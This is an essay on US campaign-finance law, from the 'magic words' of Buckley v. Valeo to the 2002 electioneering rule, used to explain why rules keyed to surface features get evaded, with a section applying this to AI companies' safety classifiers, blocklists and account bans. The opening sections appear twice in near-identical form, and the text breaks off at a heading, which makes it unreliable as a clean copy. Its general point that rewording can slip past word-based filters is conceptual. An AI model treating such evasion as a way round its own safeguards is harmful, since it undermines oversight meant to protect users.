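# Why rules keyed to surface features get evaded, and what that means for AI usage policies

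## Rules that look for words and tests that look at function

Many laws and company policies restrict messages of a certain kind, such as appeals to vote, threats or requests for help with a crime. Enforcers can identify these messages by checking the text for some feature, such as a phrase, or by asking what the message does, whatever its wording. US election law has tried both methods since the 1970s, and companies that offer AI models to the public now face much the same choice when they enforce their terms of use.

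In *McConnell v. Federal Election Commission* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court compared two imaginary advertisements. One urges viewers to "vote against Jane Doe". The other condemns Jane Doe's record on some issue and then tells viewers to "call Jane Doe and tell her what you think". The justices saw little difference between them. For about a quarter of a century, though, the law had treated such ads differently because of a list of phrases, such as "vote for" and "defeat", in the Court's 1976 decision *Buckley v. Valeo*. These phrases became known as the magic words. An ad that used them counted as express advocacy, a message that explicitly urges the election or defeat of a candidate. An ad that didn't use them counted as issue advocacy, a message that discusses a public issue without explicitly urging a vote.

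Advertisers had good reasons to want their ads classed as issue ads. Political parties could pay for express advocacy only with "hard money", meaning donations within the federal limits on who may give and how much. Corporations and unions could not pay for it from their general treasuries and had to raise money for a separate political fund. Issue ads were free of these restrictions, and their sponsors did not have to disclose who they were. "Citizens for Better Medicare" was a platform for an association of drug manufacturers. "Republicans for Clean Air", which ran ads in the 2000 presidential primary, consisted of two brothers. Individuals could already spend as much as they liked on express advocacy if they acted independently of the candidate, so the brothers presumably chose issue ads for the secrecy.

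### Rules and standards

A surface feature is something a reader can identify in a message without judging its purpose or effect, such as a word, a date or a grammatical form. A functional test depends on what a message or act does, whatever its wording. A bright-line rule is one where people can tell in advance, from a few plain facts, how it applies. A standard is a legal test that leaves the decision-maker to judge each case, often through a word like "reasonable".

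Surface features tend to appear in bright-line rules and functional tests in standards, but a bright-line rule need not be a list of phrases. In 2002, Congress replaced the magic words with another bright-line rule, which applied to a broadcast that named a federal candidate, aired within a set period before the election and could reach at least 50,000 people in the relevant electorate. The U.S. Supreme Court called these components "easily understood and objectively determinable", and none of them depends on how the ad makes its appeal. Under the functional standard that the Court adopted in 2007, the question is whether an ad has any reasonable reading other than as an appeal to vote for or against a specific candidate.

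Discussions of why a lawmaker would choose a rule or a standard usually start with *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992), by the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow. The paper distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a court or agency supplies the content of a standard afterwards, when it judges what somebody did. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour is a rule in this sense, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard.

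A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because lawmakers have to decide in advance where the line should go. A standard is easier to write but harder to use, because each person who wants to obey it has to predict what a court will decide, perhaps with a lawyer's help, and the court has to work out where the line falls in every case. So rules tend to work better when the same situation comes up very often, since lawmakers only have to do the work once. Standards tend to work better for conduct that is rare or varies a lot.

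Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires, which is normally a point in favour of rules. In the case of the magic words, however, this meant that advertisers could easily see how little the law required.

The failure of the magic words is weak evidence against more elaborate rules, because the magic words were about as crude as a rule gets. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates the question of how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour from the question of when somebody supplies that detail. Drafters can make a rule as detailed as they like, so if a rule covers too much or too little, the reason may be that it is crude, not that lawmakers fixed it in advance.

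Standards do not always stay open-ended. *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) examines what happens after the Supreme Court chooses a standard. Lower courts may develop subsidiary rules to help them apply it, understandably, since judging every case from scratch is slow, but in several areas of law the Supreme Court has told them not to. If those rules rest on surface features and the people they affect learn them, evasion becomes possible again, even though the law is still called a standard.

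### How an AI company applies its policy

A usage policy is an AI company's published set of rules on what people may use its products for. The company has to turn it into software and staff procedures before it has any effect. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes several layers of safeguards in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). First, policy staff work with the engineers who fine-tune the model so that it learns to decline harmful requests. Safety classifiers, which are separate programs that label requests or answers as allowed or not, then run alongside the conversation. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, each prompted or specially trained to detect a particular kind of violation. When one flags a possible violation, the company can add instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether. Finally, the company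 can act against accounts, with measures ranging from warnings to termination, and can base these on patterns that show up only across many interactions.

OpenAI has similar layers. Its *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files, among its detection tools. Trained staff then assess flagged activity in context because, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

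These tools differ in what they respond to. A blocklist tests only surface features. A reviewer who reads a whole conversation to work out what the user was trying to do is applying something close to a functional test. Trained models and classifiers are harder to place. Their developers may intend them to respond to harm, but it takes experiments to find out whether they have learned to respond to harm or to words that often accompany it.

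Anthropic also weighs clear rules against judgment in *Claude's constitution*, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The company generally favours judgment, arguing that it adapts to new situations, while rules can produce bad results when a model follows them rigidly. It favours rules where errors would have severe consequences, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation.

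I think defining "manipulation" more precisely reconciles that last exception with the story of the magic words, in which people exploited the firm line.

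## Rules that look for words and tests that look at function

Many laws and company policies restrict certain kinds of messages, such as appeals to vote, threats or requests for help with a crime. Enforcers can identify these messages by checking the text for some feature, such as a phrase, or by asking what the message does, whatever its wording. US election law has tried both methods since the 1970s, and companies that offer AI models to the public now face much the same choice when they enforce their terms of use.

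In *McConnell v. Federal Election Commission* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court compared two imaginary advertisements. One urges viewers to "vote against Jane Doe". The other condemns Jane Doe's record on an issue and then tells viewers to "call Jane Doe and tell her what you think". The justices saw little difference between them, but the law had treated them differently for about a quarter of a century. The distinction went back to the Court's 1976 decision *Buckley v. Valeo*, which listed phrases, such as "vote for" and "defeat", that lawyers call the magic words. An ad that used these phrases counted as express advocacy, which explicitly urges the election or defeat of a candidate, while an ad without them counted as issue advocacy, which discusses a public issue without explicitly urging a vote for or against anyone.

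Advertisers had good reasons to want their ads classed as issue ads. Political parties could pay for express advocacy only with "hard money", meaning donations within the federal limits on who may give and how much. Corporations and unions could not pay for it from their general treasuries and had to raise money for a separate political fund. For issue ads, parties could use donations from outside the federal limits, corporations and unions could use their treasuries, and sponsors did not have to disclose who they were. "Citizens for Better Medicare", for example, was a platform for an association of drug manufacturers, and "Republicans for Clean Air", which ran ads in the 2000 presidential primary, consisted of two brothers. Individuals like the brothers could already spend as much as they liked on express advocacy if they acted independently of the candidate, so for them the attraction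 was presumably the secrecy.

### Rules and standards

A surface feature is something a reader can identify in a message without judging its purpose or effect, such as a word, a date or a grammatical form. A functional test classifies a message or act by what it does, whatever its wording. A bright-line rule lets people determine in advance, from a few plain facts, how it applies. A standard is a legal test that leaves the decision-maker to judge each case, often through a word like "reasonable".

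Surface features tend to appear in bright-line rules and functional tests in standards, but a bright-line rule need not be a list of phrases. When Congress moved beyond the magic words in 2002, it chose another bright line, covering broadcasts that named a federal candidate, aired within a set period before the election and, in races for Congress, could reach at least 50,000 people in the relevant electorate. The Supreme Court called these components "easily understood and objectively determinable", and none of them depends on how the ad makes its appeal. The test the Court adopted in 2007 is a functional standard, based on whether an ad can reasonably be read as anything other than an appeal to vote for or against a specific candidate.

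Explanations of why a lawmaker would choose a rule or a standard usually start with the work of Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when the content of the law is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a court or agency decides the content of a standard afterwards, when it judges what somebody did. In this sense, a ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard.

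The timing determines who has to work out where the line should go. Rules take a lot of work to write because lawmakers have to do this in advance. A standard is easier to write but harder to use, because each person who wants to obey it has to predict what a court will decide, perhaps with a lawyer's help, and the court then has to work it out again in every case. So rules tend to save effort overall when the same situation comes up very often, since lawmakers do the work only once. Standards tend to be better for rare or very varied conduct.

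Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to act in line with the law when they can easily find out what it requires. This is normally a point in favour of rules, but the magic words also made it easy for advertisers to learn how little the law required.

The failure of the magic words is weak evidence against more elaborate rules, because they were about as crude as a rule gets. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separated the question of how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour from the question of when somebody supplies that detail. Drafters can make a rule as detailed as they like. If a rule covers too much or too little, the cause may be its crudeness rather than the fact that lawmakers fixed it in advance.

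Standards do not always stay open-ended. *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) examines what happens after the Supreme Court has chosen a standard. Lower courts may want to develop subsidiary rules for applying it, since judging every case from scratch is slow, but in several areas of law the Supreme Court has told them not to. If subsidiary rules rest on surface features, and the people they affect get to know them, those people can evade the standard as they would a rule.

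### How an AI company applies its policy

A usage policy is an AI company's published set of rules on what people may use its products for. It reads a little like a statute, but it has little effect until the company turns it into software and staff procedures. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes several layers of safeguards in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). First, policy staff work with the engineers who fine-tune the model so that it learns to decline harmful requests. Separate programs called safety classifiers then run alongside the conversation and label requests or answers as allowed or not. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, each prompted or specially trained to detect a particular kind of violation. When one flags a violation, the company can add instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether.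 The company can also act against accounts, with measures ranging from warnings to termination, and can base these on patterns that appear only across many interactions.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has similar layers. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files, among its detection tools. Trained staff then assess flagged activity in context because, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

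A blocklist is a pure surface test. A reviewer who reads a whole conversation to work out what the user was trying to do is applying something close to a functional test. Trained models and classifiers are harder to place. Their developers may intend them to respond to harm, but it takes experiments to find out whether they have learned to do that or to respond to words that often accompany harm.

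Anthropic also weighs clear rules against judgment in *Claude's constitution*, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. It generally favours judgment, arguing that judgment adapts to new situations while rules can misfire when a model follows them rigidly. It considers rules most useful where errors would be very serious, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation.

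"Manipulation" covers two activities, and a firm rule protects against only one of them. This is why that last case seems to conflict with the story of the magic words, where people exploited the firm line itself. Someone can try to persuade the decision-maker by piling up reasons until a bad request looks acceptable, and a firm rule is a good defence because it leaves nothing to argue about. Someone can also change the message so that the rule no longer applies to it, and then firmness doesn't help. The rule is open to this kind of evasion when the speaker can change the feature that triggers it without giving up anything of value.

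### Two reasons for missing

A word-based rule can miss its target because people drop the word to escape the rule, or because they never needed the word in the first place. The U.S. Supreme Court gave both reasons in discussing the magic words, saying that advertisers could easily evade the line by leaving the words out and "would seldom choose to use such words even if permitted".

The best evidence for the second reason comes from the candidates' own ads. A candidate's campaign had to use hard money whatever its ads said, so it gained nothing by avoiding magic words. Yet only 4% of candidate ads used them in the 1998 election cycle, and 5% in 2000. Douglas Bailey, a political consultant, testified that phrases like "vote for" are clumsy and that the most effective advertising leads viewers to their own conclusion. Some consultants may also have avoided the words out of habit, after working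 for parties and interest groups that had a reason to avoid them, but habit is unlikely to explain why about 95% of the ads lacked them.

A rule that looks for a particular word can miss prohibited messages because senders avoid the word or because the messages would never have contained it. Suppose people send 100 prohibited messages, and 5 of them contain the word. The rule catches those 5 until the senders learn about it and drop the word, and then it catches none. Evasion accounts for only 5 of the 100 misses, since the other 95 messages never contained the word, but someone who saw only the final result might blame evasion for all of them. If 90 of the messages had originally contained the word, the rule could still have ended up catching none, and evasion would have accounted for 90 of the misses.

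The remedies differ too. Against evasion, an enforcer can try keeping the marker secret, changing it from time to time, or picking a feature that senders cannot drop without loss. A campaign ad may well be better without "vote against", but it loses much of its purpose if it never mentions the candidate. Secrecy doesn't help catch messages that never contained the marker. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a fraud has little reason to call it a fraud, even if no one is checking for the word, so the enforcer needs a different feature or a functional test to catch that request.

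### Measuring the errors

A rule also catches some permitted messages, such as a news report that quotes a campaign slogan. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people also send 900 permitted messages and 9 of them contain the marker. The people who send these have no reason to adapt, so they keep writing as they did before.

| Measure | Definition | Before anyone adapts | After senders drop the marker |
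|---|---|---|---|
| Missed violations | Share of prohibited messages that the rule lets through | 95 of 100 (95%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |
| False positive rate | Share of permitted messages that the rule catches | 9 of 900 (1%) | 9 of 900 (1%) |
| False discovery rate | Share of caught messages that were permitted | 9 of 14 (64%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |

The false positive rate stays at 1% throughout, even though by the end every message the rule catches is innocent. Two people can therefore cite correct figures and still disagree about whether the rule is very accurate or worthless.

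The false discovery rate also depends on how common violations are. A much better test might flag 80% of prohibited messages and 1% of permitted ones. Among the 1,000 messages above, it would flag 80 prohibited and 9 permitted messages, a false discovery rate of about 10%. Among 100,000 messages of which only 100 are prohibited, it would flag 80 prohibited and 999 permitted messages, a rate of about 93%. This is a practical worry for AI companies because their classifiers run over enormous amounts of ordinary use. Anthropic mentions trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and names limiting enforcement on benign content as one of the difficulties.

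Enforcement statistics can be mistaken for error rates. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. The overturned bans are about 0.1% of all bans and about 3% of appeals, but neither figure is the false discovery rate, which is the share of bans that were mistaken. Most banned users never appealed, and some of them may have been innocent people who opened an account elsewhere. Those who did appeal are unlikely to be typical. Estimating the false discovery rate would require re-examining a random sample of the bans, and estimating missed violations would require examining a sample of the accounts that Anthropic didn't ban.

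## The magic-words line of 1976 and the advertisements that avoided it

The magic words began as a fix for a vague statute. One of the limits Congress added to the Federal Election Campaign Act in 1974 barred people from spending more than $1,000 a year "relative to a clearly identified candidate". Candidates, the main parties and most of the press had their own limits or exemptions, so this one applied mainly to private citizens and groups acting independently. Anyone who broke it risked a year in prison and a $25,000 fine. In *Buckley v. Valeo*, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that the limit would make it a federal crime to buy one quarter-page advertisement about a candidate in a major city newspaper.

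### How the Court arrived at a list of phrases

Congress had defined "expenditure", "candidate" and "clearly identified", but not what made spending "relative to" a candidate. Read broadly, the phrase could cover any paid message that mentioned a politician who was up for re-election. The same sentence of the statute also mentioned spending "advocating the election or defeat" of the candidate, and the justices used those words to interpret the vague ones. The appeals court had already done this and thought it solved the problem.

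The Supreme Court disagreed, because it doubted that anyone could reliably separate advocacy of a candidate's defeat from discussion of the issues. Politicians campaign on their positions, and members of Congress vote on the bills that people argue about. An advertisement attacking a senator's vote on a tax bill informs people about the bill and also gives them a reason to vote against the senator. The justices borrowed an argument from *Thomas v. Collins*, a 1945 case about a registration requirement for union organisers. If the law depends on whether listeners take general praise of unions as an invitation to join, speakers can't be sure what they may legally say, and they will "hedge and trim" to be safe.

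This objection applied equally to judging a message by its effect on the audience and to judging it by what a court might later infer about the speaker's intent, which left only the words themselves. Congress had already required an explicit reference to the candidate, such as a name, a photograph or a nickname like "Ike", and the Court now required an equally explicit call for the candidate's election or defeat. Footnote 52 gives eight examples, five favourable ("vote for", "elect", "support", "cast your ballot for" and "Smith for Congress") and three hostile ("vote against", "defeat" and "reject"). The justices introduced them with "such as", so they did not present the list as complete, but they also insisted on "express terms". Lower courts spent the next twenty years arguing about which of the two phrases should carry more weight.

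The Court narrowed the spending limit to cure its vagueness, then struck it down, partly because it was now so narrow. Anyone who left out the explicit words could spend any amount on promoting a candidate. The Court thought it naive to suppose that people who wanted to buy influence "would have much difficulty devising expenditures that skirted the restriction". It concluded that such an easily avoided limit did too little against corruption to justify the burden on speech. The justices also doubted that independent spending was as corrupting as a large donation, because the Act already treated coordinated spending as a donation, and a candidate might find an advertisement made without their involvement useless or even harmful.

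In the opinion that introduced the magic words, the Court also predicted that advertisers would avoid them. It kept them anyway because the Act also required disclosure. People who spent more than $100 a year "for the purpose of influencing" an election had to report it, and the Court found this phrase as vague as the other one and gave it the same narrow reading. This time the provision survived. The justices conceded that the gap in its coverage "might have been fatal" if Congress had only wanted to close a loophole, but they reasoned that disclosure also informs voters and that reporting some of the spending is better than reporting none. Congress then wrote the express-advocacy standard into the statute, as Pepper (1997) recounts in *Recasting the Issue Ad*.

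### The free-speech case for a narrow line

There is a serious argument for the magic words. The worst effect of a vague speech law may be on people who are never prosecuted. When the boundary is unclear and crossing it could mean prison, they "steer far wider of the unlawful zone", a phrase the Supreme Court quoted from its earlier cases. A false positive rate does not include these losses, because it counts only the messages that people send and leaves out, for example, an advertisement that a group drops on the advice of a cautious lawyer.

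Vague laws also let enforcers pick their targets. This is especially uncomfortable in election law, where the speech in question is often criticism of the people in office.

Precision would not have been enough, because even a perfectly clear law can reach speech it should leave alone. *Regulating Electioneering* (Moramarco, 1998) calls this problem overbreadth and distinguishes it from vagueness. Its example is the "Harry and Louise" campaign of 1993 and 1994, in which health insurers paid for ads showing a couple worrying about President Clinton's health care plan. The ads were about a bill, and no national election was pending. But they may have turned some viewers against Democrats, so a rule covering everything that influences an election could have applied to them. Requiring explicit electoral words addresses both vagueness and overbreadth.

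Timing is another argument for a list of phrases. A campaign ad has little use after election day, so a speaker who wins in court two years later has still lost the chance to speak. The Supreme Court considered whether people could protect themselves by asking the election regulator for an opinion in advance, but rejected the idea because most of those at risk had no right to ask for one. With a list of phrases, speakers can check an ad themselves before it runs.

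On this view, the narrow line was a choice about which errors to accept. Missing an electioneering ad leaves voters ignorant of who paid for it, or lets a company spend money it shouldn't. Catching the wrong ad can mean prosecuting a citizen for criticising the government. Someone who thinks the second error is far worse can accept a very high rate of missed violations, so showing that the rate was high does not refute them. But it still matters whether the rule achieves anything for the burden it imposes, and the spending limit had failed that test.

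### From a list of phrases to a test of meaning

The Court next took up the line in *Federal Election Commission v. Massachusetts Citizens for Life* (1986). The defendant, an anti-abortion group, had printed more than 100,000 copies of a "Special Edition" before the state's 1978 primary elections. On the front page, the group promised "everything you need to know to vote pro-life". Inside, it listed the roughly 400 candidates with a "y" or an "n" for their positions on three issues, and printed photographs of 13 who agreed with it. It also included a disclaimer that it was not endorsing anyone.

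The flyer had cost less than $10,000, but a corporation had paid for it from its treasury, which federal law forbade. Justice Brennan, writing for the Court, held that this prohibition too applied only to express advocacy, and that the flyer was express advocacy despite its disclaimer. It told readers to vote for pro-life candidates and identified those candidates, so it was "in effect, an explicit directive", only marginally less direct than "Vote for Smith". The group still won, because the Court found the prohibition unconstitutional when applied to a non-profit formed to promote political ideas.

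Both sides of the later argument could use this decision. Those who wanted explicit words could point to the word "vote" in the flyer, while those who wanted courts to read for meaning could point out that the justices had to put the pieces together, because no single sentence named a candidate and asked for a vote. The decision also extended the line to corporate spending, for which it was badly suited. The Court had tolerated the gap in the disclosure rule because partial information still has value, but a ban has little effect if a company can escape it by rewording its ad.

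A few weeks later, in January 1987, a federal appeals court went much further in judging an ad by its meaning. Harvey Furgatch had published a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* on October 28, 1980, a week before the presidential election, under the headline "Don't let him do it". In it he accused President Carter of degrading the electoral process, of staying silent while his running mate called Ted Kennedy unpatriotic, and of trying to "buy entire cities" with public funds, and he repeated "And we let him" between the accusations. He warned that if Carter succeeded, the country faced "four more years of incoherencies, ineptness and illusion", and then gave the headline again. The ad used none of the eight phrases from footnote 52. Furgatch also ran it in the *Boston Globe*, spent about $25,000 in all and filed no report.

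In *Federal Election Commission v. Harvey Furgatch*, Judge Farris (1987) held that Furgatch should have reported his spending on the advertisement. He reasoned that the eight phrases from 1976 are not the only ways to ask for a vote in English, and that a rule confined to them and their near-synonyms would protect speech only by "eviscerating" the Act. Under his test, the court reads the whole message, with limited attention to outside events, and asks whether it can reasonably be read only as an appeal to vote for or against a particular candidate. The message must have only one plausible meaning, it must call for action and not merely inform, and it must be clear that the action is voting. The speaker's private intentions are not decisive, and the context cannot supply a meaning that the words don't support.

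For this ad, the test depended on what a reader could do in response. Newspaper readers couldn't sue Carter for his remarks or arrest him, and a call for impeachment would have been aimed at a different audience. With the election a week away, readers could refuse to "let him" only by voting for someone else.

This is a good reading, and the result seems right, but the case also supports the other side. The trial judge had concluded from the same page that the actions it recommended "obviously did not include voting the President out of office", according to the Federal Election Commission's *FEC v. Furgatch; FEC v. Dominelli*. Judge Farris called the question "a very close call" and then declared that reasonable minds could not dispute the answer. Furgatch learned the answer in January 1987, more than six years after he published the ad. Anyone in his position in 1980 who wanted to be safe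 would have had to file a report or say less.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the Act, adopted the wider approach in a regulation that took effect in October 1995. It had been slow to accept the express-advocacy limit. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine in *Maine Right to Life Committee v. Fed. Elect. Com'n* (1996), the agency refused to rewrite its rules after the 1986 decision until the courts declared the old ones illegal. The Federal Election Commission (1995) said its new definition, 11 CFR 100.22, followed *Buckley*, the Massachusetts decision and *Furgatch*. Part (b) adopted the *Furgatch* idea that an ad could count as express advocacy without any of the listed phrases if a reasonable person would understand it as electoral advocacy.

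The Maine court was the first to review the new rule, and it rejected part (b) as contrary to the statute as the Supreme Court had interpreted it. An appeals court agreed later in 1996. In a separate case over a commercial about "Bill Clinton's vision for America", Judge Luttig rejected the FEC's position and read both Supreme Court decisions as requiring explicit words of advocacy. The FEC had little room to widen this narrow reading, because it had come from the Supreme Court and Congress had then put it into the statute. Part (b) remained in the regulations and fared better years later, but in the late 1990s an advertiser could reasonably expect most courts to look for explicit words of advocacy.

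### The growth of issue ads

Many early issue ads were about issues. The insurers spent $6.5 million on "Harry and Louise", and unions ran ads in late 1993 against the North American Free Trade Agreement. By 1996, the format had changed. Moramarco reproduces an ad from that year's campaign that accused Congressman Ganske of voting 12 out of 12 times to weaken environmental protections and of taking thousands of dollars from the corporations that benefited. The ad ended by asking viewers to call and tell him to protect the environment.

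That last line avoided the magic words and also asked for something other than a vote. Furgatch had told his readers to act, and the only action open to them was voting. Under the *Furgatch* test, an ad escapes if reasonable people could disagree about whether it seeks a vote or some other action, so the request for a phone call might have been enough to get past even that wider test. A sceptical judge could have dismissed the call as a pretext, but advertisers can add a feature that helps an ad escape a rule about as easily as they can remove one that triggers it.

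The political parties had a particular reason to like this format. In 1995, the same year as its broad new definition, the FEC ruled that parties could pay for "legislative advocacy media advertisements" partly with soft money, meaning donations outside the federal limits, even when the ads named a candidate. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *McConnell*, the two major parties' soft-money spending rose from $80 million in 1992 to $272 million in 1996 and $498 million in 2000, when it made up 42% of their total spending. Much of this money went to activities other than ads, such as get-out-the-vote drives.

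Spending on the ads grew at a similar pace. In the 1996 election cycle, sponsors spent between $135 million and $150 million to broadcast about 100 different ads. In 1997–98, with no presidential race, 77 organisations spent between $270 million and $340 million on 423 ads. In the 2000 cycle, 130 groups spent over $500 million on more than 1,100 ads. The two major parties and six large interest groups accounted for about two-thirds of the money.

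These totals are an imperfect measure of evasion because they include ads that were about legislation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which compiled the figures, found that 53% of issue ads in the 1998 cycle named a candidate. Apollonio and Carne (2005) report in *Interest Group Advocacy and the Power of "Magic Words"* that this share rose to about 90% after September 1, while the share mentioning a specific bill or regulation fell from 81% to 22%. So a good part of the spending probably did go to issue advocacy, as its sponsors said, but few of the autumn ads were about issues.

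The wording rule was not the only cause of the growth. In 1974 Congress capped what a political action committee could give a candidate at $5,000, and it never adjusted the cap for inflation, which would have raised it to nearly $17,500 by 2000. Groups with more money to spend had to put it somewhere else. Control of Congress was also unusually close in those years. The wording rule determined which ads the groups' money went into, but perhaps not how much they spent.

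Sponsors also took advantage of the secrecy by running ads under names that didn't identify them. Besides the drug manufacturers' "Citizens for Better Medicare" and the two brothers' "Republicans for Clean Air", the Supreme Court listed "American Seniors, Inc.", "Voters for Campaign Truth", "Montanans for Common Sense Mining Laws" and "Aretino Industries". Apollonio and Carne found that most groups that had run only issue ads in 1998 were no longer active by 2004. In 1976, the Court had kept the narrow line for disclosure because it would still give voters some information, but for ads like these it gave them only a made-up name.

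### What candidates did when they were free to use the words

Evasion only partly explains why ads left out the magic words, because the candidates' own ads rarely used them either. According to figures the Court cited in *McConnell*, just 4% of those ads used the phrases in 1998 and 5% in 2000.

The Brennan Center's *Magic Words* (2000) also gives 4% for 1998 but 9% for 2000. The centre, a legal institute that supported tighter regulation, counted ads by congressional candidates in 1998 and added those by presidential candidates in 2000. The Court's figure came from an expert report by two political scientists, Jonathan Krasno and Frank Sorauf. The gap might come from the addition of presidential candidates or from a different way of counting, for instance if one team counted each ad once and the other counted every broadcast. Neither source explains the gap, so the safest estimate for 2000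 is a range of 5% to 9%.

At either figure, if interest groups wrote their ads as candidates did, more than nine in ten of the ads would have escaped the rule unintentionally. Most sponsors presumably lost little by removing the phrases from the rest, since most candidates evidently felt no need for them.

Courts could have added synonyms to the list in footnote 52 or punished sponsors who deliberately cut a phrase from a draft, but both measures would have helped only with ads that contained an explicit appeal to begin with. The Brennan Center compares political ads to commercial ones such as Nike's, which use the slogan "Just Do It" and don't tell the viewer to buy the shoes. In 1976 the Court expected ingenious people to find ways around the line, but it doesn't seem to have suspected that ordinary campaign advertising already fell outside it.

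### Evidence that the words mattered

Apollonio and Carne, two political scientists, think this argument goes too far. They first object to using candidates' ads as the standard of comparison. Candidates spend much of a campaign making their names known, and asking strangers in June for a vote in November is pointless. Many incumbents face no serious opponent and don't need to ask for votes. On this view, a fairer test would look at ads from the final week of close races. The overall figures of 4% and 5% don't separate out those ads, so they may understate how often candidates use the words in them.

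Their main evidence comes from how interest groups spent their own money. Groups could use the magic words in ads paid for as "independent expenditures", but they had to report the spending, fund it from restricted sources, and not coordinate it with a candidate. Issue ads had none of these requirements. If the two kinds of ad worked equally well, no well-informed group should have paid for the more restricted one. Yet five of the 20 leading sponsors of issue ads in 1998 also made independent expenditures.

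| Organisation | Issue ads, 1998 cycle | Independent expenditures, 1998 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association | $70,731 | $1,758,132 |
| League of Conservation Voters | $301,535 | $1,335,733 |
| National Education Association | $57,078 | $1,380,931 |
| National Right to Life Committee | $46,309 | $1,290,349 |
| Sierra Club | $99,617 | $112,109 |

Apollonio and Carne write that every one of the five spent several times more on independent expenditures. Their figures support this for four of the groups, but the Sierra Club divided its money almost evenly. The five were experienced organisations. All of them appeared in *Fortune* magazine's ranking of the 100 most powerful interest groups, compared with only two of the 15 that the study classed as running issue ads alone.

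Interviews with 18 people from interest groups and six consultants and other political professionals supported the same conclusion. One political director complained that with issue advocacy "you can't really close the loop". Others described using issue ads in the spring and summer and explicit appeals near election day. Nearly all the group representatives believed that their independent expenditures could move the vote by two or three percentage points. They may have overestimated the effect, but a group that believes this will be reluctant to give up the magic words.

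The spending pattern has another possible explanation. Money in a group's political action committee is already subject to federal limits and reporting, so using the magic words in ads bought with it adds little burden. Corporations and unions can't spend treasury money on such ads at all, so the only ads they can buy with it are issue ads. A group with both kinds of money could therefore buy both kinds of ad even if it thought them equally persuasive.

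The study's sample is also small. Its issue ads come to about $10 million, almost the same as the independent expenditures, while the estimate the Court cited for issue ads in the same cycle was at least $270 million. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the larger one includes the parties and many ads that were not about candidates, and the smaller one covers airtime in 75 media markets. Even so, the sample leaves out most of the money, so it is a poor guide to where the money went. In the 2000 cycle, interest groups made about $26 million of independent expenditures, a record for recent elections but far less than the $500 million that parties and groups together put into issue ads.

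A more modest finding survives, and it corrects the usual story. Some experienced groups saw a real difference between asking for a vote and merely implying it, so they gave something up by leaving out the words. The Court went too far in *McConnell* when it called the magic-words test "functionally meaningless". But Apollonio and Carne judge the test by whether it separates stronger appeals from weaker ones, whereas the disclosure law was meant to show voters who was trying to influence them. A voter in 1998 could look up the American Medical Association's $1.76 million of independent expenditures, but had no official record of the $477,000 that a group called We the Parents spent on issue ads, or of who had paid for them.

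## The election-calendar rule of 2002 and the dispute over its error rate

The Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002 left the magic-words rule in force and added a second test for television and radio ads. An ad that met all four elements of this test was an "electioneering communication", whatever words it used. Corporations and unions could not pay for one from their general treasuries, and sponsors had to report their spending.

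| Element | What brings an ad within the rule | How a sponsor could stay outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | It runs on broadcast, cable or satellite | Use newspapers, direct mail or the internet |
| Candidate | It refers to a clearly identified candidate for federal office | Leave the candidate out |
| Date | It runs within 60 days before a general election or 30 days before a primary | Run it earlier, or after the election |
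| Audience | If the candidate is running for Congress, it can reach at least 50,000 people in that state or district | Run it somewhere else |

All four are surface features, like the magic words, but campaign advertisers would find most of them harder to give up. An attack ad has to identify its target, and voters may have forgotten a June ad by November.

Judge Leon's *Memorandum Opinion* set out evidence for this in 2003, when he and two colleagues heard the first challenge to the law. Much of it came from Kenneth Goldstein, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin, whose students had judged the purpose of interest groups' ads from the 2000 campaign. About 80% of the ads they considered electioneering had run in the last 60 days before the election, compared with about 19% of the others. In Senate races, 89% of the group ads that named a candidate in those 60 days ran where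 the race was competitive.

*Buying Time 2000* (Holman and McLoughlin 2001) found that 96% of the groups' electioneering ads lacked magic words, so the old rule missed nearly all of them. A 60-day window would have missed about 20%, and the extra window before primaries might have caught some of those. But sponsors made all these ads before the 2002 law, when they had no reason to avoid the window.

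The medium was probably the easiest element to change. Neither Furgatch's newspaper ad nor the Massachusetts anti-abortion flyer would have been an electioneering communication, however close to the election it appeared. The law's opponents argued that a rule with such gaps was unconstitutional. Leon disagreed, because the record showed that the problem was in broadcasting and Congress did not have to regulate everything at once.

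Congress also wrote a fallback definition, which did not depend on the election calendar, in case the courts rejected this one. It covered any broadcast that promotes, supports, attacks or opposes a candidate and has "no plausible meaning other than an exhortation to vote" for or against someone. This functional test is close to the one Judge Farris had applied to Furgatch.

### How the Buying Time studies judged an ad

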